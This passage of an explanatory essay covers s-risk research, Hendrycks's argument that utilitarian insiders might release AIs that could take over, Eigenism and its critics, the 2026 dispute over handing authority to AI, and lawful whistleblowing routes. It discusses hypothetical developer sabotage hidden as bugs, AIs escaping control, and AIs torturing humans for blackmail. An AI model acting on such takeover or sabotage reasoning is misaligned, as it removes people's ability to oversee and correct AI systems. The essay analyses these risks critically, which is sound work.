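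The other line of research concerns conflict between powerful AIs. The Center wants AIs to use safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements to change how a conflict plays out so that nobody does worse than they would have otherwise. Suppose two AIs are about to bargain over a resource, with a 10% chance that the talks fail and they fight. The fight would leave each of them 50 points worse off. They could agree to bargain exactly as before but let an arbitrator settle any breakdown by awarding each side what it would have won in the fight. Each AI then gains 5 points on average. This works only if both really do bargain as before, because an AI that no longer fears a fight may push harder and cause more breakdowns. The Center has started drafting policies on these agreements to propose to AI companies, and is also studying when attempts to promote them might undermine them.

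The Center's other plans reflect the same fear of doing harm by accident. One project develops ways to check whether a measure against s-risks, including any of the Center's own, could make things worse. The Center sought $400,000 for 2026, and one of the few positions it wanted to fund was for this work.

It also needs the cooperation of AI companies. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, many promising technical measures have to go through AI laboratories, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so the Center made good relations with them its main aim for that year. One act of sabotage by somebody close to the Center could end those relations. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because *2025 Plans* is partly an appeal for donations and much of the research on when to intervene is not public.

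### Rules for talking about s-risk

People who work on s-risk and people who work on extinction have also written guidelines for discussing each other's concerns. The Effective Altruism Foundation, then the parent organisation of the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (2019) for people worried about s-risk. The Foundation considered cooperative communication the responsibility of anyone who writes about these topics, and one of the easiest ways to help those who hope for a flourishing future. In *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Center summarised the guidelines as advising writers to be nuanced about pessimistic views of the future, consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, keep to practical questions where possible, and anticipate how readers might misunderstand or misrepresent them. After talking to staff at the Open Philanthropy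 Project, a large funder, the Center committed to following the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

Nick Beckstead wrote a counterpart, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, for organisations that care most about humanity's survival. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2020 pointed out that the two sets of guidelines ask for different things. The Foundation encourages suffering-focused writers to include some of the best arguments against their own views and, where appropriate, to mention how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. Beckstead only encourages writers focused on humanity's survival to discuss the practical concerns of suffering-focused people. The commenter thought this difference might be fair.

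Knutsson, who once worked on s-risks at the Center under its old name, the Foundational Research Institute, thinks it was not. He accuses people in effective altruism of censoring research and suppressing debate behind the scenes. His main example is a $1,000,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and the two sets of guidelines, which were not public at the time. The Foundation has since published the guidelines, but the grant still makes it hard to tell how much suffering-focused writers moderated their tone out of conviction. Conviction probably played some part, since Tomasik was urging compromise with other value systems years earlier.

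The guidelines also make the public record harder to interpret. If pessimistic writers follow them, their essays will look milder than their private opinions, and readers can't tell from the essays alone how many of these writers would welcome an empty world.

### Staying motivated

The Center for Reducing Suffering has published advice on how to keep working to reduce s-risk without burning out. People are naturally drawn to goals that are concrete, achievable and within their control, but reducing s-risk is abstract and never finished, and success may have no visible result. The Center therefore suggests working towards nearer goals that serve as proxies, such as keeping sadistic or vengeful people out of power, designing AI systems that fail safely, and helping society settle disagreements by compromise. Many people who have never heard of s-risk also want these things. The Center specifies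 that it means "non-extinctionist" efforts.

Its personal advice is mostly ordinary, recommending sleep, exercise, self-compassion, and patience in building skills. It also warns readers against becoming obsessed with their own impact and asks them to be patient when they crave action or certainty, since holding back is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. This advice is relevant to violence, given Bartkus's grief and the Zizians' lost sleep. But nobody has measured whether it changes anyone's behaviour, and some of it could make an anxious person worse. For example, it tells readers that reducing s-risks could be the best thing they ever do and that increasing them could be the worst.

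### A ban and a warning

Metzinger imagined a benevolent AI that wanted humanity to stop existing, but he himself proposes that governments regulate research. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted scientists and philosophers to keep refining the ban, so that it could end early or continue after 2050 depending on what they learned. The proposal is sweeping, but it is an ordinary political demand that parliaments could adopt, amend or reject. The main difficulty is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. The ban could cover almost no AI research or most of it, depending on how officials interpret "knowingly risks".

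*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that campaigners should warn leaders about suffering as well as death. It says that leaders have lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades and see a weapon that could kill everyone as something to get before their rivals do, but that they would not see an AI that kept their children alive and in pain the same way. The essay compares this prospect to hell, which medieval nobles feared enough to pay for cathedrals and monasteries. It also proposes a rule that engineers and regulators could apply: never build AI that can cause sustained human suffering. A regulator could then act as soon as a system used threats to keep control, without first settling how likely extinction is.

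Readers of the essay disagreed that warnings are failing because death sounds too mild. They added that s-risks are more speculative than extinction, and that talk of hell makes the subject easier to dismiss as religion in scientific language. One pointed out that fear of extinction has moved many people to act on climate change. The essayist answered that American Republicans detest the climate movement and that religious language might reach the Trump administration.

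The medieval comparison is worrying because the same fear of hell that led people to fund monasteries also led them to go on crusade, which is one of the essay's own examples. The essay also claims that aligning just one AI could do net harm, because other AIs would then have a reason to torture humans in order to blackmail it. A frightened reader could take that as an argument for obstructing alignment work. The essay asks only for restraint and regulation, but its author can't control what conclusions readers draw from an appeal based on terror. The Foundation's guidelines seem to be the safer model, even though they produce duller essays.

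### Hendrycks's "insider threat"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made the most direct accusation that a moral theory makes AI developers dangerous. His essay for AI Frontiers is the one that quotes Critch's estimates of how many AI professionals would accept extinction. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Total utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, regardless of family, nation or species.
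2. AIs may be able to feel pleasure and pain, and if they can, their well-being counts too.
3. AIs could greatly outnumber humans and get more pleasure out of each watt of electricity.
4. So giving nearly all resources to AIs would produce the greatest total well-being.
5. People who want the greatest total would accept some risk of human extinction to get it.
6. People who hold this view, or lean towards it, have a lot of influence in AI companies.
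7. So their influence is an "insider threat", and the government should stop it from guiding AI development.

To support step 4, Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more from resources than humans do. The paper describes a compromise that would give them 99.99% of everything and leave 0.01% for humans. Hendrycks thinks this small share shows that utilitarians prioritize the AIs, and would choose them over humans if they couldn't have both.

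Step 5 doesn't require anyone to want humans dead. Hendrycks imagines the public voting to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians inside a company might see this as a permanent loss of well-being and release AIs that could take over. They might think doing so is worth the risk of human extinction.

The evidence for step 6 is thin. Hendrycks points out that senior people at Anthropic once shared a house with, or married, founders of effective altruist organisations, but this is very little evidence of what they would do if they lost a vote. He also quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Both have worked at Forethought, a think tank rather than an AI company, and Davidson was comparing AI rule with one person ruling the world.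 The clearest example from inside a company is an xAI employee who posted accelerationist opinions, seeing more intelligent machines as humanity's rightful heirs. He did not argue from utilitarianism or do anything beyond posting, and he soon announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts.

People can also accept the early steps and stop well before step 4. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books whose principles would allow the interests of animals or AIs to displace those of humans on a huge scale. All three books recommend fairly conservative measures. The reviewers think the books underplay where their principles lead, which supports Hendrycks's reading of the theory. But the conservative recommendations also suggest that people who believe in impartial concern often don't act on its most radical implications.

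An "insider threat" is normally someone who might misuse access their employer has given them. Hendrycks identifies a belief that could tempt a person to do this, but does not identify anyone who has done it. If the government excluded people from AI work because of their moral philosophy, it would mostly penalise people who have done nothing wrong.

### Hope for bliss and fear of suffering

Hendrycks is writing about total utilitarians who hope for a universe of happy AIs. A developer who fears s-risks has a different motive, although the two may agree about some futures. Assuming that human happiness outweighs human suffering, they would rank four possibilities like this:

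| Future | Total utilitarian | Strict suffering minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that feel only bliss replace humans | Best | Joint best |
| Humans stay in charge | Second | Third |
| Nobody is left | Third | Joint best |
| AIs that suffer terribly replace humans | Worst | Worst |

Both would prefer blissful AIs to humans, so Hendrycks's charge could also apply to some suffering-focused people. But the suffering minimiser places no value on the bliss and would consider an empty world just as good.

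The difference becomes clear when the result is uncertain. In an invented example, a future under human control is worth 1. Releasing the AIs has a 50% chance of producing a universe of bliss worth 10,000, a 1% chance of producing a universe of torment worth −10,000, and otherwise produces an outcome worth 0. A total utilitarian values the gamble at 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 and takes it. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness values it at 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000. If human life contained a little suffering, that person might value human control at slightly less than zero, but would still choose it over the gamble.

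Fear of s-risk is therefore a reason not to release the AIs in Hendrycks's scenario. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that utilitarian reasoning doesn't support delay as straightforwardly as effective altruists tend to assume, but that a utilitarian could justify delay by arguing that misaligned AI would lead to immense suffering.

The suffering minimiser could also be tempted to cause an extinction that leaves no AIs behind, or to do anything else that reliably prevents minds from expanding into space. Hendrycks's scenario is about employees who can't bear to lose a glorious future, and his essay doesn't discuss suffering minimisers. A company that screened its staff only for the motive he describes would miss someone who can't accept the risk of a terrible future.

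### Replies from utilitarians

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of the essay among effective altruists, one participant objected that successionism is a poor reason to build superintelligence. A misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals, which probably would not include anybody's well-being, so someone who wants happy AIs needs to solve alignment first, just like someone who wants happy humans. Another participant replied that an AI whose goal was its own well-being might do very well at that while killing people. This is possible, but such a goal would be a strange accident. The first participant's objection works better as a reason for caution than as a defence of utilitarians, because a developer confident of having solved alignment could ignore it.

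Another reply was that utilitarians can favour human control, since they may doubt that AIs can feel anything, suspect that AIs' lives would be bad, or lack confidence that AIs would create a flourishing future. The participant who made this reply added that effective altruists worry about extinction "almost obsessively". The survey by Schubert and colleagues of people focused on existential risk supports that remark. However, the respondents may have been concerned about the future that extinction would prevent, and Hendrycks could answer that happy AIs would fill that future just as well.

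The same participant complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a principle, but Hendrycks's objection differs from a slave owner's. He fears that impartiality would lead developers to wrong people, while accepting it would have required slave owners to stop doing so.

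### Eigenism

As an alternative to utilitarianism, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each agent should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to it. An agent adds up everyone's well-being w, multiplied by a connectedness score c between 0 and 1:

S = Σ c × w

An egoist sets c to 1 for themselves and 0 for everybody else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks wants a value in between, based on how much information beings share, such as memories, values and history. If several beings carry the same piece of information, they split the credit for it. A trillion generic AIs would share almost no history with humanity and would split the credit for whatever they did share, so on this measure replacing people with them would be a loss.

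Hendrycks also argues that an AI that serves hundreds of millions of users in the same way is deeply connected to none of them, and loses nothing of itself if it destroys them. He would prefer AIs to build private, long-term relationships with particular people, so that protecting those people becomes part of the AI's own interest.

Adelstein, whom Hendrycks had quoted as a supporter of handing control to AI, responded with *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. One of his objections is especially serious for anyone worried about s-risks. Suppose someone is torturing Bob, whose connectedness is c and whose well-being is −w. If there are n identical copies of Bob, each has a connectedness of c/n, and the total is

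n × (c/n) × (−w) = −cw.

Under Eigenism, the number of copies cancels out, so torturing a million copies of a person is no worse than torturing one. An AI that ran the same simulation of agony a trillion times would cause the kind of suffering that s-risk researchers fear, but under Eigenism that suffering would count only once.

The theory also gives too little weight to strangers. On Adelstein's reading of the estimates in Hendrycks's appendix, a person matters about 360 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does. At that rate, 50 more years of life for each of eight billion such strangers would count for about as much as 13 more months of one's own. A participant in the online discussion calculated from the same estimates that the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and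 accepts that there may be better ways to measure connectedness. He also thinks officials should act on behalf of their whole community. But a theory meant to stop developers from gambling with humanity should not allow a developer to sacrifice most of humanity for an extra year of life.

### The dispute about handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, rival executives argued in public about whether AI should take over decisions from people. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that refusing to let AI decide looks irrational or even unethical once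 it clearly prevents more deaths than people do.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he suggested AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to humans, and he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources. He had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

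Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, Castro (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his statement. He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as faster and more decisive than democracy, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word" to government by AI. He added that he had already opposed AI laboratories usurping power, which by implication included usurping it to give it to an AI. Axios stood by its report.

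The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks are compatible with his denial, since an AI can control a car's brakes without governing anyone. His remark about an economy in which AIs distribute resources comes closer to describing government by AI, though he offered it as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values. Much of what Mills reported was about the beliefs of Amodei's employees, which his denial can't settle.

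Nobody on either side mentioned astronomical suffering. Mills's reasons for handing over authority to AI are better medicine and fewer accidents. Whether handing it over would be an extreme action depends mainly on who agrees to it. Voters have consented if they let AI run air traffic control and can reverse the decision. But a company that installed an AI as a government because its staff thought the AI wiser would be taking the decision away from everyone else, which Amodei says he opposes.

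### Lawful ways to act on a worry

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

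Coxon's stated fear was death, not suffering. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which could include s-risks, though he didn't say so.

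Coxon wanted a political response. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria, everyone else loses* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes him telling Fox News that countries have no choice but to cooperate, because an arms race would be disastrous. By June 2025, at least ten people had already left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A drawback of resigning is that if only the most worried people leave, those who remain will be less worried on average.

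California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain staff who report a serious public danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

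The Act has gaps for someone worried about s-risks. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not every engineer, and it doesn't specifically protect public posts like Coxon's. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee who thought an AI was about to escape control and hurt people could use the Act, but one who thought the company's own programs were suffering probably couldn't, because programs aren't legally people.

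Companies can also ask for rules that would bind both their rivals and themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who feel unable to slow down safely on their own and want governments and other outside institutions to restrain everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amodei has argued for mandatory testing and audits. The policy researcher Helen Toner suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of waiting until just before release, when commercial pressure is strongest. Regular assessment would also suit s-risks better, since an AI could run simulations that suffer even if the company never released it.

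A worried employee may resign, report the danger and testify to a legislature, and the company may still carry on. Someone certain that astronomical suffering was coming might conclude that lawful methods had failed and that only sabotage remained. But sabotage, unlike a leak such as Ellsberg's, gives nobody else a chance to judge whether that person is right.

### No known case

As of December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have committed sabotage, seized control or tried to cause human extinction out of fear of s-risk. Hendrycks doesn't cite an extreme act by a utilitarian developer either, though he had good reason to.

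How much this shows depends on how many developers have had such a fear, which nobody knows. Suppose there have been 50 for five years, and each had the same chance every year of doing something drastic that became public:

| Yearly chance for each person | Chance of no known case in five years |
|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 78% |

On these assumptions, the absence of recorded cases is strong evidence that fear of s-risk does not often lead developers to extreme action, but it is almost no evidence about whether one in a thousand would take such action each year.

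Some acts might also stay hidden. An engineer who sabotaged a training run could blame a bug, and a company that found out might dismiss the engineer without publicity. Even if an act became public, the culprit might give a different motive or none. The record is therefore more informative about spectacular attacks, which are hard to conceal, than about covert training or small delays.

Opportunities for extreme action are also changing. For most of the past decade, even a determined person could not have used an AI to seize control of a country or kill everyone, because no developer had access to one powerful enough. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited by The Straits Times. AI Frontiers presents such automation as good news, because companies will depend less on employees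 with dangerous views and governments will find it easier to step in. But a developer planning something drastic would also need help from fewer colleagues, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse or report the plan.
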